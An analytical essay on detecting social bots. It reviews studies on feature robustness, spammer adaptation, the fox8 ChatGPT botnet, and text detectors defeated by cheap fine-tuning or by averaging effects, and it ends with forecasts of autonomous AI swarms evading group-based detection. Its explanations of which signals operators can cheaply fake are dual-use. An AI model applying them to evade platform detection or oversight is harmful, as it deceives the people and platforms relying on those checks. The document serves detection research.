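*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) shows how easily a shortcut can be mistaken for a discovery. Katyal trained a random forest on 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts. Using only profile information, such as account age and follower count, it reached an AUC of 0.977, while a forest that used only text reached 0.830. Katyal concludes that platforms should rely mainly on an account's history, because operators can now rewrite text cheaply with a language model.

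In the dataset, 46% of the accounts labelled "human" had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. A typical human account had about 9,800 followers and a typical bot about 175. The median in Elmas's sample of active Twitter accounts is close to the bot figure, so by follower count an ordinary user looks like one of the bots. Removing the badge wouldn't solve the problem. When Katyal dropped it along with five other profile features, AUC fell by only 0.001, probably because follower counts carry much of the same information.

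Katyal also applied the forest to 100 accounts from TwiBot-20, but had no labels for them, so could only inspect the results. The highest scores went to accounts with almost no followers or tweets and names such as Richard37226643. The verified account of the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, with 15.3 million followers, had one of the lowest. Katyal calls this suggestive evidence that the classifier transfers, but a classifier that had only learned to recognise famous people would have given the same result.

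## How accounts change in response to detection

Malicious accounts change in response to detection through selection and deliberate adaptation. In selection, a platform removes the bots it can detect, so those that remain are harder to detect on average, and operators copy them when they need new accounts. In deliberate adaptation, operators test or infer what gets an account removed and change their accounts to avoid it.

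Selection can quickly weaken a detector even if no operator understands how the detector works. Suppose a platform has 1,000 bots, half with blank profiles and half with filled-in ones. Its detector catches 90% of the blank ones and 10% of the others, which removes 500 bots and leaves 50 blank and 450 filled-in. If operators bring the number back to 1,000 by copying the survivors, 900 of the bots will have filled-in profiles, and the same detector will catch only 18% of them all. After another round, it will catch 11%.

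Bot code is easy to copy because much of it is public. According to *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, one study counted more than 4,000 public code repositories for Twitter bots in 2016, and another found more than 40,000 public bot repositories by 2018.

Operators of malicious accounts need some information about a detector to adapt to it, and platforms publish part of that information. Twitter, for example, let an account follow more than 2,000 others only if it had enough followers, so spammers knew they needed followers and could buy them from websites. Operators could also look up their own accounts on Botometer.

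Selective removal of accounts and adaptation by their operators are hard to tell apart from outside, since both leave more bots with filled-in profiles. But a research detector that only publishes scores removes no accounts, so if bots change in response to it, their operators are adapting.

### The cost of a disguise

It pays an operator to change a feature if the change saves more than it costs:

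(*d*₀ − *d*₁) × *V* > *c*

An operator gains from changing an account when the change reduces the expected loss from removal by more than it costs. Suppose losing an account costs the operator $1. If a profile photograph lowers the chance of removal from 60% to 50%, it is worth up to 10 cents, and a stolen photograph costs almost nothing. If an account several years old has only a 20% chance of removal, it is worth 40 cents more than a new one with a 60% chance. An operator who would have to pay $5 extra for the old account will use new ones and accept the losses. A political campaign that values each account at $100 will pay the extra $5, because the old account is worth $40 more to the campaign.

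Features that are easy to change, such as the biography, photograph and posting rate, are the first to stop helping a detector. Account age and genuine followers stay useful longest, though less so against operators with valuable accounts.

Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2013), in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, applied similar reasoning to 25 features. They defined a feature's robustness as the cost of evading it minus the spammer's profit, and rated 15 features low, six medium and four high. They also ranked the 18 features in their detector by how well each separated spammers from other accounts, measured by AUC. The table shows seven of those 18.

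| Feature | Robustness | AUC rank among 18 | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets with a link | Low | 2 | Software can add any number of harmless tweets |
| Average follower count of the accounts it follows | Low | 13 | Following a few celebrities raises the average |
| Share of tweets sent by unregistered programs | Medium | 3 | Posting by hand takes labour |
| Accounts followed, divided by followers | Medium | 15 | Websites sell followers |
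| Account age | High | 7 | Nobody can change the creation date |
| How many of its contacts are connected to each other | High | 6 | The strangers a spammer follows rarely know each other |
| Accounts followed, divided by their median follower count | High | 16 | About half of the accounts followed would have to be popular |

Detectors can make evasion harder by using the median follower count of the accounts a user follows, rather than the average. If a spammer follows 100 accounts with 150 followers each and then adds a celebrity with 10 million, the average rises from 150 to about 99,000, but the median stays at 150.

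The five features with the best AUC all had low or medium robustness. Developers who choose features only by how well they work on today's labelled accounts will therefore tend to include some that operators can easily change.

Evasion can also lose a spammer business, because following a circle of people who know each other makes an account look more normal but reach fewer victims. Yang, Harkreader and Gu had no data on spammers' profits, so their ratings are informed judgements. The cost of evasion also changes over time. They gave account age a high rating partly because someone had bid $1,550 for a Twitter account with about 1,390 followers, and such accounts have since become a regular product.

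### From repeated spam to the Rome accounts

Until about 2011, spam accounts had few followers and kept posting the same messages. Yang, Harkreader and Gu cite an estimate that nearly 11% of all Twitter posts in August 2009 were spam.

*Die Free or Live Hard?* (2011) studied Twitter spammers that evaded early filters. It examined 485,721 accounts, found 2,060 that spread links to malicious sites, and tested rebuilt versions of four published detectors on them. The best detector missed about a quarter of these spammers and the worst missed about 40%. The spammers that the detectors missed had more followers and more tweets than those they caught, which made them look more like ordinary accounts. One posted famous quotations between links to scam sites, and another kept rewording the same offer.

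The researchers concluded that spammers had changed their behaviour to avoid detection. This is plausible because followers were sold for between half a cent and five cents each, and software for rewording tweets was available. The comparison of follower counts is weaker evidence. A detector that relies on follower counts will miss spammers with ordinary numbers of followers, whether or not they bought them.

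With ten new features, the researchers' detector caught 85% of the spammers and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the other accounts. They then ran a version of it on 3,500 new accounts and checked the 70 it flagged. They counted 62 (89%) as correct, but 25 of these were only suspicious advertisers, whom their labelling rule excluded unless they posted malicious links. If the advertisers are counted as errors, precision falls to 53%.

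The bots that Cresci and colleagues found at the 2014 mayoral election in Rome had most of the traits that Yang's team had considered hard to acquire. Their average year of creation was 2012, about two years before the election. Most of their followers were genuine, attracted partly by photographs of young women and occasional provocative tweets. They had tweeted about 1,600 times each on average, compared with about 13,400 for one group of bots that advertised jobs.

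Their prompt retweets of the candidate gave them away. The marketing firm could improve everything else about the accounts, but it could not drop the retweets without giving up what the candidate was paying for. It could have spread them over several hours, though the candidate would have lost some early visibility. The accounts were also unusual as a group, since the dates they joined Twitter and their follower counts were much less evenly spread than those of genuine users.

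The two other groups of social spambots in the study used the same disguise. The accounts that promoted the phone app Talnts mostly posted harmless messages and occasionally recommended the paid version to a particular user. The accounts that advertised products on Amazon also mixed their links with ordinary tweets.

Cresci, Grimme and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Malicious Social Bots*, call this tendency to evolve one of the nastiest features of social bots. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* divides the evolution into three waves: simple bots until about 2011, the more popular accounts that Yang's team studied, and social spambots from 2016 onward. The dates are approximate, since the Rome accounts were active in 2014. The waves also overlap, because simple bots survive as long as they are cheap enough to replace. The crude accounts that posted scam links, for example, were created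 in 2014 on average, later than the Rome accounts and the Amazon advertisers.

### How Twitter and the detectors did

The 2017 study by Cresci and colleagues let each group of accounts operate for years and then checked which ones were still live.

| Group | Average year of creation | Accounts | Still live | Suspended by Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine accounts | 2011 | 3,474 | 96.5% | 6 |
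| Rome accounts | 2012 | 994 | 95.2% | 46 |
| Talnts promoters | 2014 | 3,457 | 96.1% | 134 |
| Amazon advertisers | 2011 | 467 | 99.6% | 0 |
| Yang's spammers | 2009 | 1,000 | 88.9% | 86 |
| Scam-link accounts | 2014 | 100 | 1.0% | 99 |
| Bought followers | 2012 | 3,351 | 25.4% | 2,462 |

The social spambots survived about as often as genuine users, so Twitter was not removing them, though it may have been able to detect them. Accounts that mostly post quotations cause few complaints, so Twitter may have had little reason to look for them.

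*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* later summarised these results as platforms removing only 5% of newer bots but 60% of older ones. The 60% depends heavily on the bought followers, which make up 2,462 of the 2,647 suspensions among the older types. Twitter had suspended 17% of the other older bots. Most of Yang's spammers, which were the oldest, had also survived.

The researchers also tested five detectors on two sets of accounts, one containing the Rome accounts and the other the Amazon advertisers. BotOrNot (the first version of Botometer) and the classifier from Yang's team judge each account on its own. The other three, from Miller and colleagues, Ahmed and Abulaish, and Cresci's own group, compare accounts with each other. Miller's method relies mostly on the text of tweets.

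| Detector | Rome accounts caught | Genuine accounts flagged, Rome test | Amazon advertisers caught | Genuine accounts flagged, Amazon test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot | 20.8% | 8% | 95.0% | 8% |
| Yang's classifier | 17.0% | 14% | 40.9% | 15% |
| Miller's method | 35.8% | 30% | 30.6% | 35% |
| Ahmed and Abulaish's method, modified | 94.4% | 6% | 93.5% | 9% |
| Method of Cresci's group | 97.2% | 2% | 85.8% | 0% |

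Yang's team built their classifier specifically for evolving spammers, but it hardly distinguished the Rome accounts from genuine ones. BotOrNot did far better on the Amazon advertisers than on the Rome accounts, probably because accounts that advertise products resemble the spammers in its training data much more closely than accounts that support a politician do.

BotOrNot also did better than the study suggests. Its published precision was 0.471 on the Rome test and 0.635 on the Amazon test. The paper describes both sets as half bots, but BotOrNot's published results are consistent with sets of about 26% and 13% bots. (The Amazon results are consistent only if 0.981, the published share of genuine accounts it passed, is a misprint for 0.918, the share on the Rome test.) With equal numbers of bots and humans, its precision would have been about 0.72 on the Rome test and 0.92 on the Amazon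 test. Its F1 on the Amazon test would have been 0.93, slightly above the 0.92 of the two best group-based methods. The study therefore shows that judging accounts one at a time failed on the Rome accounts, but not that it failed on social spambots in general.

Two of the group-based methods did very well on both sets, but the test favoured them. Cresci and colleagues had found the bots by comparing accounts, so a bot that behaved differently from the rest would probably not have been labelled. The test also left out the half of the candidate's retweeters that they did not label as bots. These probably included the candidate's real supporters, whom a group-based method is most likely to mistake for bots. The genuine accounts in the test belonged to people who had once tweeted about an earthquake and had no reason to act alike.

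Ahmed and Abulaish's method also failed at first, putting all the accounts into a single group. After seeing this result, the researchers replaced one of the method's steps, and it then succeeded on the same accounts.

Operators can adapt to group-based detection too, by making their accounts less alike or less connected. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, includes an analysis by Cyabra, a company that sells detection of fake accounts. Compared with fake accounts from 2018 to 2023, those from 2024 and 2025 interacted less with each other, used fewer hashtags and more often commented under posts by journalists and influencers, where real people would see them. Cyabra found the accounts with its own system, so the comparison may miss the best-hidden ones, and the company has a commercial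 interest in describing bots as sophisticated.

### People, hybrids and second-hand accounts

Operators can also avoid looking automated by having people write some or all of an account's posts. A troll account run entirely by hand requires labour for every post. A hybrid account requires less because a person writes only the replies or occasional personal posts, and software does the rest. At five minutes a day per account, one full-time worker can maintain 96 hybrid accounts.

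Mixing automated and manual posts weakens features that average over an account's activity. If a program shares 20 campaign posts and a person writes 80 others, a detector that measures the share of automated posts gets 20% instead of 100%. Yang and colleagues, who made Botometer, describe an experiment by Grimme and colleagues in which a supervised detector classified accounts that combined manual and automatic actions as human.

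Operators can also get features that are hard to fake by taking over accounts that already have them. A hijacked account keeps its age, followers and place in the network, including all the features that Yang's team rated as most robust. As early as February 2010, attackers used phishing to hijack thousands of Twitter accounts, including that of the BBC correspondent Nick Higham.

Hijacking also makes a correct label wrong, since an account that was human last month may now be sending spam. A detector is more likely to notice the change if it compares the account with its own past. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* describes a system by Ruan and colleagues that builds a profile of each user's normal behaviour and looks for sharp departures from it. This would not work on an account that an operator has built up gradually from the start, because its past is also fake.

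Established accounts are also for sale. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts on 11 marketplaces, with a total value of more than $64 million. That is an average of about $1,700 each, though a few expensive accounts may make up much of the total. The listings covered X, Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube and date from February to June 2024, according to a 2025 summary of the study.

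Miguel and Grégoire describe two accounts offered for sale in an undated case study for EU DisinfoLab, a disinformation research group. A politician from the Spanish party Vox bought a Twitter account with 3,000 followers for €200, and a Facebook page with about 60,000 followers was on offer from $580. They suggest that platforms should show when an account has changed its name, which would make a purchase easier to notice. Hacked accounts may be cheaper. GRC World Forums said in an undated report that a security company had found them on sale from $6, with LinkedIn accounts the most expensive at $45.

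### What a new fake account costs

New accounts without a history are far cheaper. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues compared prices in three markets in 2025. They also bought likes, comments and followers for their own test posts on seven platforms, identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered them, and checked five weeks later how many the platforms had removed. The last column below divides the price by the share that survived to estimate the cost of an account that lasts five weeks. The estimate is rough because the researchers priced different accounts from the ones that delivered the engagement.

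| Platform | Price of a fake account | Removed within five weeks | Cost per surviving account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | €0.008 | 22% | €0.01 |
| X | €0.013 | 82% | €0.07 |
| TikTok | €0.072 | 4% | €0.08 |
| Facebook | €0.086 | 39% | €0.14 |
| YouTube | €0.067 | 55% | €0.15 |
| Bluesky | €0.116 | 55% | €0.26 |
| VKontakte (Russia) | €0.715 | 96% | €17.88 |

X removed most of the fake accounts, but an operator could replace them for a few cents. In the cost model, *V* is therefore tiny for simple engagement bots, so even a cheap disguise may not be worthwhile. VKontakte was the only one of the seven platforms where removal made a lasting account expensive.

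On average the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. This average gives each platform equal weight, and without VKontakte it would be 43%. Removing an account also doesn't always remove the engagement it produced. After four weeks, 70% of the bought engagement was still there on VKontakte and 43% on X.

Part of the price of a fake account comes from phone verification, because most platforms send a code to a phone number before they open an account. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduced an index of what vendors charge to receive these codes. In the year to July 2025, the average was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. It attributes the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. A government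 can therefore use such rules to raise the cost of fake accounts, even if the accounts go undetected.

The cheap verifications are also less reliable. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%, mainly because platforms now block many virtual phone numbers. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where users can see which country a number comes from. The researchers found no similar rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about an election in another.

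### Testing detectors on simulated bots

Detectors usually improve only after researchers or platforms notice a new kind of bot, so its operators can use it unhindered until someone builds a countermeasure. In *The coming age of adversarial social bot detection*, Cresci and Petrocchi (2021) argue for testing detectors on likely future bots before operators build them.

Cresci and colleagues began this work in 2019, when they used simulated evolution to design bots that did not yet exist. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* also cites a study in which artificial examples of bots improved detector training.

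More recent simulations use language models to run the accounts. Detectors that rely on the text of posts did poorly on two simulations from 2025, BotSim and EvoBot, while detectors that use the connections between accounts mostly did much better. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that existing detectors did clearly worse when the simulated bots also had a humanlike network of connections. In La Gatta and colleagues' five-day experiment, bots that had practised against one detector were also harder for other detectors to catch.

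The result from Bu and colleagues suggests that an account's position in the network, among the hardest features to fake in 2013, may be getting easier to fake. But their simulated bots connected with each other. A real operator would also need connections with real people, which software can't guarantee, and a large group of accounts that mainly follow each other may itself be conspicuous.

Yang and colleagues worry that research that simulates bots could inspire the makers of real ones and give them an advantage. A detector trained on simulated bots may also learn the quirks of the simulation, just as other detectors have learned the quirks of a dataset. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* lists, among the field's unsolved problems, how to check that simulated bots are realistic and representative of future ones.

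## Generated text

Before language models, the operators of malicious bots had to write their posts, copy them or assemble them from templates, and all three methods left traces. Ferrara's *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, an overview written soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lists repeated content, particular keywords and a narrow range of sources among the signs that early detectors used. A language model removes most of the traces in the text but few of those outside it.

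| Signal | Older bots | Bots that use a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | Many accounts post the same sentences | Each account can word the same message differently |
| Poor grammar | Clumsy translations and automatic rewording | Fluent text in many languages |
| Narrow topics | Few posts besides the advertising | Plausible small talk on any subject |
| Inability to reply | Silence or a stock answer | Replies that fit the conversation |
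| Timing | Accounts act together or at regular intervals | The same, unless the operator also changes the schedule |
| Network | Accounts follow and repost each other | The same |
| Account history | New, hijacked or bought accounts | The same |
| Refusals | None | Posts in which the model declines the operator's request |

A language model only writes a bot's text. Other software, or a person, still controls when the accounts post, whom they follow and what they promote. The Rome accounts could have used a language model to answer the dozens of people who tried to talk to them, but they would still have had to retweet the candidate within minutes.

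### The fox8 botnet

In early 2023, ChatGPT's refusals often included the phrase "as an AI language model". Bots that posted whatever the model returned therefore sometimes posted a refusal. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. They judged that 76 of a sample of 100 accounts probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers, not to bots.

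Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three websites, one of which used the name Fox8 but was separate from the real news outlet. The sites shared an IP address, took their articles from established media and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of the sites. Yang and Menczer treated these 1,140 accounts as a single botnet, which they named fox8.

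Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. Most were more than seven years old, and many posted stolen selfies. About 26% of their tweets were original, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes. The accounts averaged 74 followers, about 14 of whom were other fox8 bots.

The connections between the fox8 bots looked less natural. Nearly all the bots followed a similar number of other bots, whereas follower counts among real users vary widely. The fox8 bots were also about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as the remaining accounts in the search were.

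The bots' recent tweets included 1,205 refusals, fewer than 1% of the total. About 81% of these came from requests for harmful or hateful content, and another 12% from requests that ChatGPT could not carry out, such as browsing Twitter. The researchers warn against concluding that the operator mostly requested harmful content, because harmless requests rarely produce a refusal.

Existing detectors did badly. Botometer, trained before ChatGPT existed, caught almost none of the accounts. GPTZero, a commercial detector of generated text, gave even the refusals a near-zero probability of being generated. OpenAI's own classifier gave the refusals high scores, but its scores for the other tweets were spread over the whole range.

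Yang and Menczer then averaged the OpenAI classifier's scores for each account. On a set of 1,140 fox8 bots and 1,140 humans, the best threshold gave an F1 of 0.84. On 1,986 random Twitter accounts, the same threshold flagged 815, or 41%. The researchers inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the classifier scored even "thank you" and "amen" above 60 out of 100.

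Later studies have often used fox8 to test detectors, but every bot in it had posted the phrase at least once. The dataset leaves out accounts in the same botnet that never posted it, and all botnets whose operators filtered out refusals or used a model that doesn't refuse. An operator who fails to remove refusals probably hasn't worked on the style of the other posts either.

Suppose 1,000 bots use language models, and 200 of them reveal themselves because their operators are careless. If a detector catches 90% of those 200 and 40% of the other 800, its recall will be 90% on a dataset of bots that revealed themselves, but 50% on all 1,000.

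The human accounts in the fox8 dataset came from four older bot-detection datasets, whose tweets were collected years before ChatGPT was released, while the bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency in 2023. A classifier trained on fox8 can therefore learn to recognise the subject or the period instead of generated text.

### Why short posts are hard to judge

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word and usually choosing a likely one. Statistical detectors such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars use language models to check whether a text's words are suspiciously predictable. Other detectors are supervised classifiers trained on examples of human and generated text.

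In either case, each word adds a little evidence. If the words contribute independently, the evidence that a text of *n* words came from a model is

log [P(*w*₁ | model) / P(*w*₁ | person)] + … + log [P(*w*ₙ | model) / P(*w*ₙ | person)]

For generated text, this sum grows on average in proportion to *n*, while its random variation grows only with the square root of *n*. A text four times as long therefore gives evidence twice as clear. A two-word post such as "thank you" gives almost none, because people and models write it the same way. The stated minimum was 1,000 characters for OpenAI's classifier and 250 for GPTZero, more than many tweets contain.

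Generated text becomes harder to detect as language models improve. Yang and Menczer cite a theoretical result by Chakraborty and colleagues that detection remains possible as long as generated and human text differ at all, but requires more text as the difference shrinks.

Watermarking can identify generated text without relying on its style. The company that runs a model slightly changes how often the model chooses certain words, and a program later checks for the pattern. But paraphrasing can weaken the watermark, and account operators who run an open model themselves can remove it.

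### Fine-tuned models

Generated posts are recognisable largely by the chatbot's default style. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, can change this style. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) measured how much harder this makes detection.

Researchers collected 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022 on 11 controversial topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each tweet, and several models then wrote new tweets from the summaries. Because the human and generated tweets covered the same subjects, a detector couldn't separate them by topic. The researchers repeated this with versions of the models fine-tuned on 800 or 2,000 unrelated tweets from 2019. Fine-tuning a model cost between 3 cents and $26.

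The table shows the share of tweets that each method classified correctly when GPT-4o wrote the generated ones. The automatic detectors were tested on equal numbers of human and generated tweets, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 800 tweets | Fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on tweets by the same version of the model | 99.9% | 72.3% | 71.6% |
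| GPTZero | 94.5% | 50.1% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, default settings | 56.9% | 51.5% | 49.9% |
| People | 61.2% | – | 53.9% |

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis. Fine-tuning removed most of both differences. In the human study, 250 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk judged single tweets rather than whole accounts. Their accuracy on the fine-tuned model's tweets was close to guessing, so fine-tuning had not introduced new oddities that people could notice but software could not.

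The classifier in the first row was trained on tweets by the same fine-tuned model it was tested on. A platform would lack those tweets, since an operator would keep a fine-tuned model private. When Dawkins's team trained the classifier on tweets by ordinary GPT-4o instead, its accuracy on the model fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets was 50.5%. Training on tweets by the version fine-tuned on 800 gave 69.4%, compared with 71.9% in the same experiment when the training tweets came from the 2,000-tweet version itself.

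The researchers conclude that detectors are brittle even when the defender has a closely related model. The results support this more strongly for the small Llama models, where switching to a related version lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 78.2% in one case. With GPT-4o the loss was small, and the main problem was that even the ideal classifier misjudged more than a quarter of the tweets. The related versions were also trained on the same collection of tweets and given the same prompts, and a platform could not count on having such a close match.

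The study covers only English tweets and two families of models that are now old. It also measures only single posts, although a platform usually has many posts from each account.

### Judging accounts by all their posts

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on imitations of real users. They used 73,521 messages in 17 languages from 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users. Two open models then wrote replies in each user's place, based on a description of the user and, in half of the tests, examples of the user's earlier conversations. This produced 263,594 pairs of real and imitated messages.

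The team tested its own detectors and several ready-made ones on held-out messages and on fox8, which none of them had trained on. To score a whole account, it averaged the scores of the account's messages. The table shows the AUC of six of the nine detectors.

| Detector | One message, team's own data | One message, fox8 | Whole account, fox8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, ready-made | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.672 |
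| GECScore, ready-made | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.811 |
| OSM-Det, ready-made | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| Classifier using linguistic features, trained on imitations | 0.858 | 0.602 | 0.907 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on imitations | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| mBERT, trained on imitations | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |

The ready-made detectors had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.62 on single fox8 messages. OSM-Det scored 0.620, down from 0.999 on the kind of data it was trained on, which is another case of distribution shift. The three neural networks trained on imitations reached about 0.72, which is still poor. Averaging each account's messages raised the best of these networks to 0.989.

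Averaging helps because chance errors on different messages partly cancel out. Suppose that a detector's scores for human and generated messages form two bell curves of equal width. If the errors are independent, averaging *n* messages makes both curves narrower by a factor of √*n*, and the AUC becomes

AUCₙ = Φ(√*n* × Φ⁻¹(AUC₁))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.72, 20 messages would give 0.995. The team measured about 0.97 for 20 messages, roughly what ten independent messages would give. One reason may be that some people consistently write in a style that the detector mistakes for a model's, and averaging preserves an error that affects all of a person's posts.

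The same reasoning applies to the results of Dawkins and colleagues. If 20 tweets carry as much information as ten independent ones, a classifier that correctly classifies 71.6% of single tweets would correctly classify 96% of accounts. The best ready-made detector correctly classified only 51.6% of tweets when they came from GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 examples. It would reach only 55% of accounts, because averaging can't help much when each tweet carries almost no signal.

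It also works less well on hybrid accounts, because human-written posts lower the average. A high average is evidence that a model wrote the posts, but not that software runs the account. Dawkins and colleagues point out that people use language models to write in a language they don't know well, and that detectors may wrongly flag some groups of writers more than others.

The team identified mBERT, which had the AUC of 0.989, as the best detector by testing on fox8 itself. XLM-RoBERTa had done best on single messages in the team's own data, so a platform without fox8's labels might well have chosen it and got an AUC of 0.972. Even an AUC of 0.989 would not justify banning accounts automatically. If bots' and humans' scores each form a bell curve, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of humans would catch about 82% of the bots. At that threshold, if 1% of accounts were such bots, only 45% of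 the flagged accounts would be bots.

Trokhymovych and colleagues say that a human should review any decision to punish an account. They acknowledge that the fox8 bots were relatively easy to spot, because they revealed themselves and date from before generated text reached its present quality. Detectors that do well on fox8 may therefore perform poorly on today's bots. The team's data came from two platforms and mostly covered popular discussions of news and politics. Some of the "human" messages on Telegram may have come from bots.

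Their other tests also suggest that detection will get harder. XLM-RoBERTa's AUC was 0.978 on messages written by the smaller model and 0.961 on those by the larger one. It fell from 0.986 to 0.953 when the models writing the messages had seen examples of the user's conversations. On messages in Chinese, it was only 0.733.

The team did not test fine-tuned models, arguing that fine-tuning a model to impersonate people takes too many resources for operators to do it widely. That may be true of a separate model for each user, but Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned a single model to write in the general style of Twitter for at most $26. A detector trained only on prompted imitations could miss accounts that use such a model.

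Grouping posts in other ways can also help. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) combined the scores of single messages by user, time and topic, and recovered simulated campaigns hidden in real data. In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, the method found increasing amounts of generated text and coordinated activity. This second result is less certain than the first because nobody knows which of those posts a model wrote.

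### TRACE-Bot

In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report even better results with a detector that combines an account's profile, the order in which it posts original tweets, retweets and replies, and the scores its tweets get from Fast-DetectGPT and another statistical detector of generated text. It was 98.5% accurate on fox8 and 97.5% on BotSim-24, a dataset of simulated bots, which were the only bots in the test that did not reveal themselves as bots.

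Both tests split each dataset's accounts at random into training and test sets. The fox8 bots in the test set therefore came from the same botnet as those in the training set, and Echeverría and colleagues had found supervised classifiers most reliable in that situation.

Wang's team also removed parts of the information to see how much each contributed.

| Information used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
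|---|---|---|
| Profile, posting pattern and tweet scores | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Tweet scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Posting pattern only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

The profile alone was as accurate as the full system on fox8 and more accurate on the simulated bots. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the first result but still call combining all three sources essential. Their figures suggest that the classifier mostly learned how bot and human profiles differ in these two datasets, and in fox8 the bots' profiles commonly mention cryptocurrency. TRACE-Bot may be good at finding more fox8 accounts, but the tests don't show that it can recognise generated text from a new operator.

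### What operators do with language models

The best evidence that malicious accounts use generated text comes from the companies that provide the models. These companies can see what a customer asks a model to write, so they don't have to guess from a post's style whether a model wrote it.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One generated comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a supposed institute in Israel that Russian operators promoted with generated posts. Its website contained copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI judged that the campaign had probably reached relatively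 small audiences. In October, OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation that planted articles and posted comments in bulk.

Operators also use models for work that never appears on social media. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. A detector of generated posts would miss this use. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) tries to measure such help as "uplift", the increase in capability that AI gives an actor.

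Most of these reports describe people using a model as a tool. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes AI as "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" foreign information operations. In the campaign it discusses, OpenAI shared information with Meta, which then removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram. A company that sees the prompts and one that sees the accounts can therefore find an operation more easily together than either could alone. *Cheap Tricks*, by the social network analysis company Graphika, compares operations with earlier predictions that generative AI would bring more actors, more outsourcing and greater scale.

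These reports leave out operators who run open models on their own computers. Government monitoring has also shrunk. DiResta (2026) notes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that the United States has dismantled the State Department's Global Engagement Center. The known cases may therefore be the less careful ones, like fox8.

Evidence about engagement is thin and mostly points to small audiences. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), China has historically struggled to attract engagement abroad, partly because its operations were less sophisticated, and generative AI makes it much easier to produce believable content. But better writing does not by itself bring an audience, as the fox8 bots wrote fluently and averaged only 74 followers each.

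Engagement with the accounts may also be the wrong measure. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University tracked how false stories about Ukraine's president, spread by the Russian campaign Storm-1516, moved from social media into Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that such operations now try to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. A few accounts with small followings could succeed at that if others pick up the story.

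### The forecast of AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) predict a much larger change. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they post, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

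A swarm could evade group-based detection methods, which look for accounts too similar to be independent, because its agents could write in different styles, post at different times and join different communities. They could also try many versions of a message and keep those that got the best response. The bots in La Gatta and colleagues' five-day experiment were a small version of this.

Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false agreement, which Schroeder calls "synthetic consensus" in UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026). People judge opinions partly by how many others seem to hold them, so a thousand apparently independent accounts could be persuasive even if each is unremarkable.

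Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and one of their own examples gives reason to doubt their forecast. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this shows the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. It could equally mean that producing enough posts was never the main difficulty, in which case using AI to produce more of them would change less than they forecast.

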